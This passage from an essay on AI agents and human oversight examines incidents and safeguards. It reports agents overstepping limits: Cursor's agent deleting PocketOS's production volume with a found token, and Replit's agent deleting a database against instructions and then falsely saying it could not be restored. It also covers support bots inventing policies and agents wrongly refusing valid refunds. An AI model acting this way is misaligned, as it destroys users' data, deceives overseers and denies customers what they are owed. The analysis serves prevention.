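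Authority to refuse has the least evidence of these conditions. None of the experiments varied it, and every participant could refuse without annoying a manager or missing a deadline, so people at work may refuse less often than the experiments suggest. Authority isn't enough either, since Citigroup's trader could have clicked "Cancel all".

Anyone who makes this reply therefore accepts much of what Green says. Review can work under some conditions, but a company that hasn't created them, or hasn't measured the result, has no grounds for treating a person's approval as a safeguard. His argument also applies to automated reviewers. A company that trusts a program with an 89% catch rate may let its agents do far more, on more important systems. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the program let through 116. If agents attempted about eight times as many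 dangerous actions under the program as under human approval, the program would let through about as many as people did.

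## Agents that change production systems

Every reviewer in the last section, human or automated, let some dangerous commands through. The damage such a command does depends largely on how the organisation has set up the systems that receive it. PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, learned this on Friday 24 April 2026.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its data on a storage volume at Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent in Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. Without being asked, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token, a long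 password that lets a program act for a user, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production volume and every backup stored with it within nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

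Crane published his account on the Saturday, when he believed that three months of data were lost. On the Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data, but some later reports mention the loss and not the recovery. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, for example, describes the missing reservations and Crane's call to his lawyers. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". No independent source has confirmed that the recovery was complete, but Crane had good reason to complain if data were still missing.

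PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, nearly all of it before repair work began. Crane wrote publicly to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible. Both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

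The two companies also describe the backups differently. Crane quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Both accounts can be true, because Railway had a recent copy it could restore but PocketOS had none it could restore itself. In November 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still carried that warning.

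They also disagree about the token. Crane, who had created it to add and remove web addresses for his services, complains that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Railway now advises customers to pick the narrowest token that meets their needs, down to one environment in one project. This scoping limits where a token works, but Crane was asking for limits on what it can do. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume.

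Railway's main change was to delay deletions. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same instruction directly deleted the volume immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends the 48 hours to those direct requests. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

The gap had already affected another customer. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* after removing the wrong production volume with the same deletion request. The customer described it as their own mistake and didn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, without mentioning Railway's disaster backups, which might have saved that customer's data too. PocketOS got its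 data back after a post that millions of people viewed, and deployers shouldn't rely on getting that much attention.

### The "confession" and the missed decisions

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a text that he and several news outlets called a confession. The text stated that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken its rules against destructive commands. A language model generates an explanation like this as it does any other answer, from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and Crane's question. The explanation may be right, but it isn't a record of what led to the request. The session log from before the deletion would be better evidence because it would show, for instance, whether the agent had looked up which environment used the volume. Crane and Railway agree on the request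 and on what the token gave access to, which is enough to work out how to prevent another such deletion.

The loss was preventable at several points. Crane could have chosen a narrower token if he had known that this one could delete volumes. Somebody could have kept the token out of a file the agent could read. The agent could have reported the login problem and left the repair to a person, but that would have depended on the agent, which already had written instructions not to run destructive commands.

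An ordinary permission prompt might well have failed here, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't include the word "production". A user who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Railway was better placed to ask, because it could have named the volume and the live service that depended on it. Crane wants these confirmations to go through a channel where the agent can't answer them, such as a text message.

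Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds. But Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him time to undo it. His service would have gone down briefly, but the data would have survived. Reversing the deletion afterwards would have been the most dependable of the human decisions that might have saved PocketOS, because by then the mistake was obvious.

Written instructions don't reliably stop an agent from making changes, as a case from July 2025 showed. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a company that offers coding tools and hosting, and had told it to make no changes without his permission. By his account, the agent deleted his live database anyway, then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried a rollback, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced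 that the company would automatically separate test databases from production ones.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Production systems failed in similar ways long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software release. The details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

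Knight was updating a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. The new release was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

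From 27 July, technicians copied the new code to a few servers at a time. One technician missed the last of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The switch came into use on 1 August, when a new trading programme began at the New York Stock Exchange. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled, because it received no instruction to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

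Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't linked to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen neither displayed it nor raised an alarm. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which reactivated Power Peg there and spread the fault to all eight.

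The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" of the release could have averted the losses. A program that compared the files on the eight servers would have done this more reliably than a second technician. The order also notes that the firm had no control comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Such a control would have worked even if nobody had understood the fault, since 212 orders were going in and millions were coming out. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, which was small compared with the trading loss.

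Knight had released the software in stages, which is standard advice. The stages gave little protection because the new trading programme hadn't started, so the early servers received none of the orders they might have mishandled.

### A procedure for one team

Suppose the online shop whose actions were rated in an earlier section wants its agent to maintain the live site. The order of the work matters because the early steps protect the shop even when reviewers and later steps fail.

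The team begins by separating the credentials for the test copy from those for production. An agent working on the test copy should have no way to read a production password, so the team also has to search shared folders and old configuration files for forgotten tokens. Without this separation, a mistake in a test can reach customers, as happened at PocketOS. The team has to keep test data separate from production data too. In October 2011, after a weekend exercise, Knight's traders kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

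Next, the team gives each credential the narrowest permissions that still allow the work. An agent that diagnoses faults usually needs only read access. The team should check what a token can do by trying a forbidden action on a disposable test volume, since Crane's token could do far more than he had created it for. Narrow permissions limit the damage when an agent misjudges a task or finds a credential it wasn't meant to use.

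The system that receives the action then has to enforce approval. If the only safeguard is an instruction to ask first, the agent can misread or ignore it. The hosting system should hold the agent's request until a person signs in separately and releases it. Railway's dashboard has a feature like this, which collects changes for review and applies them only when somebody clicks "Deploy". The team must make sure that the agent's own credential can't deploy the changes, and that every other route to the same action is equally strict. Abdelwahab claims that an agent connected through Railway's newer interface can't "go rogue" because it has only a fixed set of tools. That holds only while the agent can't find a token for the older interface, and the agent at PocketOS found one.

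Delayed deletion comes next, to protect the shop from deletions that somebody wrongly approved. The delay has to be longer than the team might take to notice a mistaken deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay runs out at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before the staff return at 9 on Monday. A week would be safer, with an immediate message to whoever is on duty. The agent's credential must not let it shorten the delay.

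The team also keeps at least one backup in a separate account, under a credential the agent never holds, so that no single command can delete both the data and the backup. Backing up daily limits the shop's loss to about a day of orders, whereas Crane's only usable backup was three months old. Railway's own backups can be restored only into the project and environment they came from, which is another reason to keep a copy elsewhere.

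The agent can now start releasing changes, first to a small share of customers. If the shop takes 6,000 orders an hour, a ten-minute fault spoils 1,000 orders when it reaches everyone and about ten when it reaches 1% of customers. The small share must include customers who use the changed feature, as Knight's experience shows. Before the release goes further, a program should also confirm that every server has the intended version.

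The team rehearses rolling back to the previous version before it needs to. It should practise from a half-finished release, with old and new code running side by side, because Knight's engineers made things worse in that situation. A rehearsal also exposes changes that a rollback can't reverse, such as emails that customers have already received. Restoring a Railway backup takes between a few seconds and a few minutes and leaves the old volume in place, so a team has little reason not to practise it.

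Finally, the team names a person and a deputy who may stop the agent or take the service offline. Both need permission to do so before anyone knows the cause of the problem. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the firm kept losing money while they looked for the fault. The team should also list an emergency contact at each supplier, so that nobody has to look for help on social media.

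### More changes than people can read

These precautions work best against sudden, visible damage, and less well against a code change that looks sensible and passes its tests but contains a subtle error. Many companies rely on colleagues to catch such errors by reviewing one another's code.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a tool that shows cloud customers their costs, after the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said it had since required peer review for access to production. The two accounts can both be true, since an agent can choose a bad action that only excessive permissions allow it to carry out.

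The rule described earlier, that a senior engineer must approve less senior colleagues' AI-assisted code changes, came after more outages. This approval might catch an agent's bad advice if the advice ends up in a code change. It would not have stopped the December deletion or the one at PocketOS if the agent ran the command directly, because there would have been no code change to review.

Sign-off also uses the time of people who are hard to replace, and a study of another company suggests how quickly that time runs out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review, and it is merged when it joins the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212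 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not have caused all of that increase, because developers chose when to start using it. The study's main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

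The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, about nine times as many changes now go without human review. People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but they couldn't keep up with the increase in volume.

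*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

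The company in He and colleagues' study might reply that nothing went wrong, since reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly as a share of pull requests. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because lenient reviewers also let most changes through.

The flat revert rate is more informative. Engineers would probably have reverted a larger share of changes if the reduced review had let through many more obvious defects, so the flat rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is also consistent with the lost human reviews never having caught much.

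But customers are affected by the total number of faulty changes, which can grow even if the revert rate doesn't. If 2% of changes need reverting, 1,000 changes a month lead to 20 reverts and 3,100 changes lead to 62. At this company, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times. Engineers also fix many defects with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, although He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes were for old code or new. Defects that nobody notices don't lead to reverts either, and fewer people were now looking for them.

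The measure also gives every revert the same weight. Reverting a misspelt label and reverting a release like Knight's would each count once, so a company could report a flat rate for the year it lost $460 million. The PocketOS deletion would not have counted, because it was not a pull request.

A team can work out how many changes it can review carefully before its agents exceed that number. For example, five engineers who can each review four changes a day, at half an hour per change, can review 20 in total. If their agents produce 60 and every change must have a reviewer, each change gets ten minutes. The team would do better to reserve careful review for changes that affect payments, access rights or the structure of its data, and to rely on automated tests and small first releases for the rest. If more than 20 changes a day need careful review, the agents should produce fewer.

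### A permission table for the shop

The table applies all this to the shop's agent. The on-call engineer is the person on duty for emergencies, and a database's schema is the structure of its tables. The hosting system must run every timer and enforce every limit so that the timers and limits still work when the agent makes mistakes.

In most rows, the agent changes nothing if nobody answers. That would be a poor rule for restarts, live settings and rollbacks, because the site may already be failing when the agent asks. For those, the team decides in advance which action is safe enough for the agent to take without an answer.

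| Action | What a person does | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read service logs | Sets limits beforehand and has passwords and customer details removed | The service's owner, once | The agent keeps its existing access and gets no more |
| Open a pull request | Reviews serious changes before they merge; tests cover the rest | For serious changes, an engineer who didn't give the agent the task | A serious change stays unmerged |
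| Release a merged change | Checks errors and orders after the release to 1% of customers | The on-call engineer approves the wider release | After an hour, the old version returns |
| Restart a service | Sets a limit of one server at a time and two restarts an hour | The on-call engineer, for anything beyond the limit | The agent stops at the limit and the alarm goes to the deputy |
| Change a live setting | Confirms within ten minutes that the site still works | The on-call engineer | The old setting returns automatically |
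| Change a database schema | Approves the plan, then approves again before the agent removes any old data | The database's owner | The change doesn't start or, if it has started, the old data stay |
| Create or widen an access token | Approves the exact permissions and an expiry date | The security lead | The request lapses after a day |
| Roll back a release | Rehearses it beforehand and watches it run | The on-call engineer | A rehearsed rollback goes ahead; for any other, the deputy decides whether to take the site offline |
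| Delete a production volume | Approves the named volume in the hosting system, after which a seven-day delay begins | The data's owner and a second engineer | The volume stays |

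## Agents that deal with customers

When an agent wrongly refuses a customer a $40 refund, the shop may never find out. Its systems keep working, and the case looks just like a correct refusal in its records. The customer might complain, but many people will decide that $40 isn't worth an afternoon and buy elsewhere next time. By contrast, when an agent deletes a shop's production volume, the site fails and staff usually find out within minutes.

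The customer also had no say in how much human judgment the company kept. Crane chose his coding agent and his hosting company, but someone who asks an airline for a refund deals with whatever agent the airline has installed. An agent that can't pay or change anything can still cost the company money, because customers act on what it tells them.

### What the agent may say

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's answer that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that said Air Canada did not reduce fares after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price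 tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada would not pay it.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means that a business failed to take reasonable care over a statement and a customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The link to the correct page did not excuse Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

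Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal seems to have made two C$10 addition errors, since the damages should have been C$670.88 based on its own figures for fares and taxes.

Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision and does not bind courts. The decision rests on carelessness rather than contract, so it does not turn every chatbot's offer into a binding promise. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the text, and a company that did so might do better. The case is also not evidence of how often current AI systems invent policies, because Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT was released and Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked.

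A later case did involve an invented policy. In April 2025, users of Cursor, the coding tool that Crane's company later used, were logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes how users who asked why received an email from "Sam", an AI system, which said the logouts were expected under a new login policy that did not in fact exist. According to eWeek, the email claimed that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription for security reasons.

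Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised on Reddit. In the reply reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he said the company had changed how it secured sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the problem. Customers may well have been reporting a real fault, which the support system explained away. Press accounts mention cancelled subscriptions and threats to cancel, but give no number.

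Cursor then began to label its AI replies. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A label might have made some customers doubt Sam's answer, but it would not have corrected the answer.

Both false answers were about company policy, and a deployer can restrict what an agent says about policy more tightly than what it says about other subjects. The agent could be allowed to state a rule only when it can quote the rule from a published page, and a separate program could check that the quoted passage exists and supports the answer. At Air Canada, this check could have caught the contradiction with the linked page. At Cursor, it would have found no passage, and the question would have gone to a person. With this restriction, some customers will wait for an answer that the agent would have guessed correctly.

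### What the agent may do

Refunds are the easiest action to limit because each has an amount. A limit on each payment isn't enough, though, because someone who learns that the agent pays up to $50 without approval can make six claims for $45. Similarly, a size limit on each order would not have stopped the 2010 futures sale. The shop also needs a monthly limit per customer, and a total limit for all customers that stops payments if a trick spreads.

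A cancellation has no amount attached, and other customers' actions may make it impossible to undo. An airline can restore a cancelled seat only until somebody else buys it. The agent should therefore tell the customer what they will lose, ask for confirmation, and, where possible, wait a few minutes before processing the cancellation.

Changing an account can do more damage than the request suggests. If a fraudster gets the agent to change the email address, they may be able to reset the password and take over the account. The hosting or account system, not the agent, should send a warning to the old address and delay the change so that the real owner has time to object.

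Companies easily overlook refusals when they list an agent's actions, because a refusal moves no money and only closes a case. A deployer who starts the list from the agent's tools and passwords, as recommended earlier, could miss refusals entirely, since an agent needs no special permission to answer "no".

### Refund limits and wrong refusals

Suppose the online shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 6,000 are for less than $50 and average $25, 3,000 are for $50 to $200 and average $100, and 1,000 are for more than $200 and average $400. In each group, 90% of the requests are valid. The agent wrongly refuses 5% of the valid requests and tries to pay 10% of the invalid ones.

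When the agent proposes a payment above its limit, an employee spends six minutes on the case. The employee stops half of the wrong payments and mistakenly refuses 1% of the valid ones. All these numbers are invented, as are those for the last two rows of the table, which add a check on refusals.

| When an employee decides | Staff hours a month | Wrong payments | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
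| Payments above $50 | 346 | 80, worth $5,000 | 484 |
| Payments above $200 | 87 | 95, worth $6,500 | 459 |
| Payments above $200, and refusals if the customer asks | 114 | 104, worth $7,265 | 405 |
| Payments above $200, and every refusal | 222 | 140, worth $10,325 | 189 |

The agent sends 3,460 payments to employees with a limit of $50 but only 865 with a limit of $200, which saves about 260 hours. At $30 an hour, those hours would cost nearly $7,800 and prevent only $1,500 in wrong payments. The shop should therefore choose the higher limit under the rule for when to ask a person.

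Neither limit helps the 450 customers whose valid requests the agent refuses. Both limits apply only to payments the agent proposes, so no employee sees these cases. The lower limit slightly increases the number of wrong refusals, because employees check more valid payments and reject a few of them.

The shop owes the 450 customers it wrongly refused $38,250, nearly six times what it loses to wrong payments under the $200 limit. But its accounts record wrong payments as losses and wrong refusals as money saved. A manager who counts only the company's losses could adjust the payment limit for years without noticing that wrong refusals are the larger error.

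Refusals therefore need their own rule. Suppose an employee checks each refusal before the customer receives it, reversing 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reversing 5% of the correct ones. Checking the agent's 1,350 monthly refusals takes 135 hours. The correct reversals return $22,950 to 270 customers who were entitled to it, and the mistaken ones cost the shop $3,825 in extra wrong payments. Including the checks on payments above $200, the total is 222 hours, compared with 346 hours for the $50 limit.

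The weakest of these assumptions is that employees would catch 60% of wrong refusals. Anthropic's testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the check would return $5,355, not much more than the $4,050 it costs in staff time. But a third of the refusals in this example are wrong, so employees would see errors often enough to keep looking for them.

Reviewing refusals only when customers ask for a person takes less staff time but corrects far fewer mistakes. If one refused customer in five asks, employees review 270 cases in 27 hours and correct 54 wrong refusals. The other 360 wrongly refused customers never ask. A shop that can't afford to check every refusal could check those worth $50 or more. That takes 54 hours and covers 82% of the money wrongly withheld, but it leaves out customers who were refused smaller amounts, and $25 matters a good deal to some of them.

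### When to hand over a case

An amount and a customer's request for a person are both clear triggers for a handoff. The agent should hand off at the first request, since the customer may have already explained the problem twice. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had relied heavily on an AI assistant, adopted this as a principle in May 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that customers should know "there will always be a human if you want", according to Entrepreneur's *Klarna CEO Reverses Course By Hiring More Humans, Not AI*.

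Distress and vulnerability are harder to recognise. Bankwest (2026), an Australian bank, describes a chat system that estimates a customer's mood from their words and tracks it for staff. Such a system can miss someone who writes calmly about a desperate situation, and it may flag someone who is merely rude. The subject of a message is often a better guide than its tone. A question about a bereavement fare means that somebody has died or is about to, so a rule that sent such questions to a person would have applied to Moffatt's message whatever its tone.

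The handoff should also stay in the channel the customer chose. Bankwest points out that chat lets survivors of domestic violence contact the bank discreetly. An agent that recognised such a case and arranged a phone call could put the customer in danger.

An agent should pass a policy question to a person when it finds no relevant passage, or finds two that conflict. At Cursor, the number of similar questions could also have triggered a handoff. If thirty customers report the same new problem in a morning, an engineer should hear about it even if the agent has an answer for each of them.

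Safin and Balta warn that escalating too often or too vaguely makes a service worse to use and erodes trust in it. If an agent has so many triggers that it passes a customer to a colleague after every second question, the customer has little reason to start with the agent.

### What the employee sees and can change

When a Bankwest employee takes over a conversation, they receive its full context and an AI-generated summary. At Bankwest's parent company, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the system passes sensitive conversations to a specialist while the AI stays in the background and offers summaries and possible replies, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*.

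A summary saves the customer from repeating everything, but it can leave out the decisive fact. A summary of Moffatt's case might have read, "Customer requests bereavement fare after travel. Policy does not allow this." Both sentences would have been true, but an employee who read only this would have refused the refund. The top of the employee's screen should show any promise the agent has made, in its original words, next to the policy passage the agent relied on.

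Bankwest next plans to have AI match each enquiry with the relevant policy and recommend a response to the employee. This could make answers faster and more consistent. But if the system that refused a claim also recommends a refusal to the person reviewing it, the customer hasn't really had a second opinion. For disputed decisions, the employee could record their own view before seeing the recommendation.

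An employee who takes over from a chatbot needs to be able to act on the facts as well as see them. Moffatt exchanged emails with people at Air Canada for weeks and sent them a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. On 8 February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The handoff led to a correction for future customers, but Air Canada still did not pay Moffatt the fare difference, and Moffatt had to bring a claim. It is unclear from the tribunal's decision whether the representative lacked the authority to pay or chose not to use it.

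A company can prevent disputes over an agent's promises with a standing rule. If the transcript shows that the agent made a promise and the customer acted on it, an employee may honour it up to a set amount without asking a manager. At Air Canada, a ceiling of C$1,000 would have covered the whole dispute. Honouring the promise would have cost less than the award with interest and fees, and no employee would have had to defend the claim.

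### What resolution rates leave out

Companies that use these agents usually publish the share of conversations the agent finishes. In a Microsoft case study quoted by iTnews, a Commonwealth Bank manager put it at about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026. The bank measured this itself, and Microsoft sells the platform. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that almost nine in ten conversations were resolved without an employee's help, but the manager's wording, "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel", does not quite rule out help from an employee in the chat.

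A resolution rate doesn't measure accuracy. If an agent resolves 84,600 of 100,000 conversations but gives a wrong answer in 3% of the resolved ones, it has misinformed 2,538 customers, and its resolution rate is the same as if it had misinformed none. Sam's email would probably have counted as a resolution if the customers had believed it.

Repeat enquiries are a better measure, because a customer who got a bad answer may come back. When Klarna introduced its assistant in 2024, it reported that repeat enquiries fell by 25% and the average conversation dropped from 11 minutes to two, according to Fortune (2024). The assistant handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. These are Klarna's own figures. Repeat enquiries also fall when customers give up.

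Fifteen months later, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the chatbots were cheaper than people but produced "lower quality", and Klarna began to recruit people again. Many reports called this a reversal. A Klarna spokesperson disputed that in a statement quoted in Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* and described the hiring as a small pilot to complement the AI.

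The later figures fit the spokesperson's description better. By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the beginning of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to company figures in CX Dive (2025). Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) adds that Siemiatkowski did not think hiring was the right approach at the time. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported that headcount across the whole company, not just customer service, had fallen 49% since late 2022. So Klarna handed more work to AI while making it easier to reach a person. The only evidence on errors is its chief executive's admission about quality, which doesn't include an error rate.

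In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced the number of calls. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, staff said instead that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

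Neither account shows that the bot gave customers wrong answers, and the bank did not admit that it had. The bank also did not give up on replacing staff. Information Age, citing Bloomberg, reported in 2026 that an outsourcing company had cut hundreds of jobs that supported the bank's chat service. In May 2026, the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that smaller teams would do some of its work, according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*.

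A company can misjudge its staffing even if its agent makes no mistakes, because the agent takes the easy cases first. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, published an opinion piece arguing that employees are then left with only the hardest and most frustrating work, so they tire and make more errors. The piece offers no data, but arithmetic supports part of the argument. Suppose 800 of a company's 1,000 daily calls take five minutes each and the other 200 take twenty. An agent that handles all the short calls removes 80% of the calls but only half of the work, leaving 4,000 of the original 8,000 minutes. If a manager then cuts staff by 80%, the remaining employees can cover only 1,600 of those 4,000 minutes.

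Other employers have made similar misjudgments. The best-known figure comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm with an interest in the findings. In its survey of 2,000 US hiring managers, 32% reported that their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and then rehired for the same role, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, avoided the problem by keeping its people. Its chatbot could handle about 47% of enquiries, and the company retrained many service employees as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*.

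### Where the law requires a person

EU law limits which decisions about customers a company can fully automate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

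Refusing a $40 refund is probably not significant enough, although a customer could argue that the refusal has a legal effect if the law entitles them to the money. Refusing an insurance claim or closing a bank account is a much clearer case.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could escape the rules because it had not refused the loan, and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

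The same reasoning could apply to a customer service team that nearly always follows a vendor's fraud score. Having an employee click "confirm" does not necessarily take the decision outside Article 22 either, because guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

Article 22 doesn't require prior approval. A company that relies on contract or consent can let the agent refuse first and provide a person afterwards to customers who ask for one. In the refund example, this arrangement leaves 405 wrong refusals a month. A deployer can therefore comply with the article and still leave most of its mistaken refusals uncorrected.

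Lawmakers have been loosening these limits. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances, but keeps the right to human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

Article 22 covers only decisions, so it would not have given Cursor's users a right to speak to a person about their logouts. A newer EU law, Directive (EU) 2023/2673, covers financial services sold at a distance and applies from June 2026. If the seller uses a tool such as a chatbot, consumers can ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain passed a broader customer service law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies and basic services a right to ask for a person. In the US, a 2025 Senate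 bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers to a person in the United States if they ask.

### Whether every customer should have a right to a person

Customers pay for employees through higher prices, including customers who would have been happy with the agent. A broad right to reach a person can also slow things down for those who need one most. Suppose one employee handles difficult cases, which take ten minutes on average, and customers arrive at random. In a simple queueing model, customers wait an average of 20 minutes when four arrive each hour and 50 minutes when five do. One extra caller an hour who wants to know the opening times therefore more than doubles the wait for someone locked out of a bank account.

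People are also less consistent than programs. Two employees may treat the same late return differently, and a customer who argues well or knows which number to call may get a refund that others don't. An agent that applies one rule to everyone could be fairer to customers who don't like to argue.

But consistency is a benefit only when the rule is right. Air Canada's chatbot may have given the same false answer to everyone who asked the same question. A person can notice when a rule produces an absurd result in a case its author did not foresee, and can depart from the rule if they have the power to do so. Customers may also value human involvement for its own sake. Safin and Balta cite Diebel and colleagues, who found that people consider a decision fully delegated to AI less fair than one in which a person takes part.

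The objection that human staff cost too much is much stronger for general questions than for disputed decisions. A shop has little reason to pay someone to repeat its opening hours, and a customer who gets them from an agent loses nothing. But a customer who has lost money, an account or a claim, or who relied on an agent's promise, needs someone who can reverse the decision.

Somebody has to decide who qualifies for this narrower right. If the agent decides, a customer whose complaint it misreads has no way to reach a person. It would be safer to let customers claim the right by saying that they dispute a decision. Some would use it to skip the queue, but the extra work would be limited because only customers who have been refused can dispute a refusal. Even if every refused customer in the refund example asked for a person, the shop would spend 135 hours a month on their cases, less than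 half the time it would spend checking payments above $50.

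## Testing the arrangement and changing it

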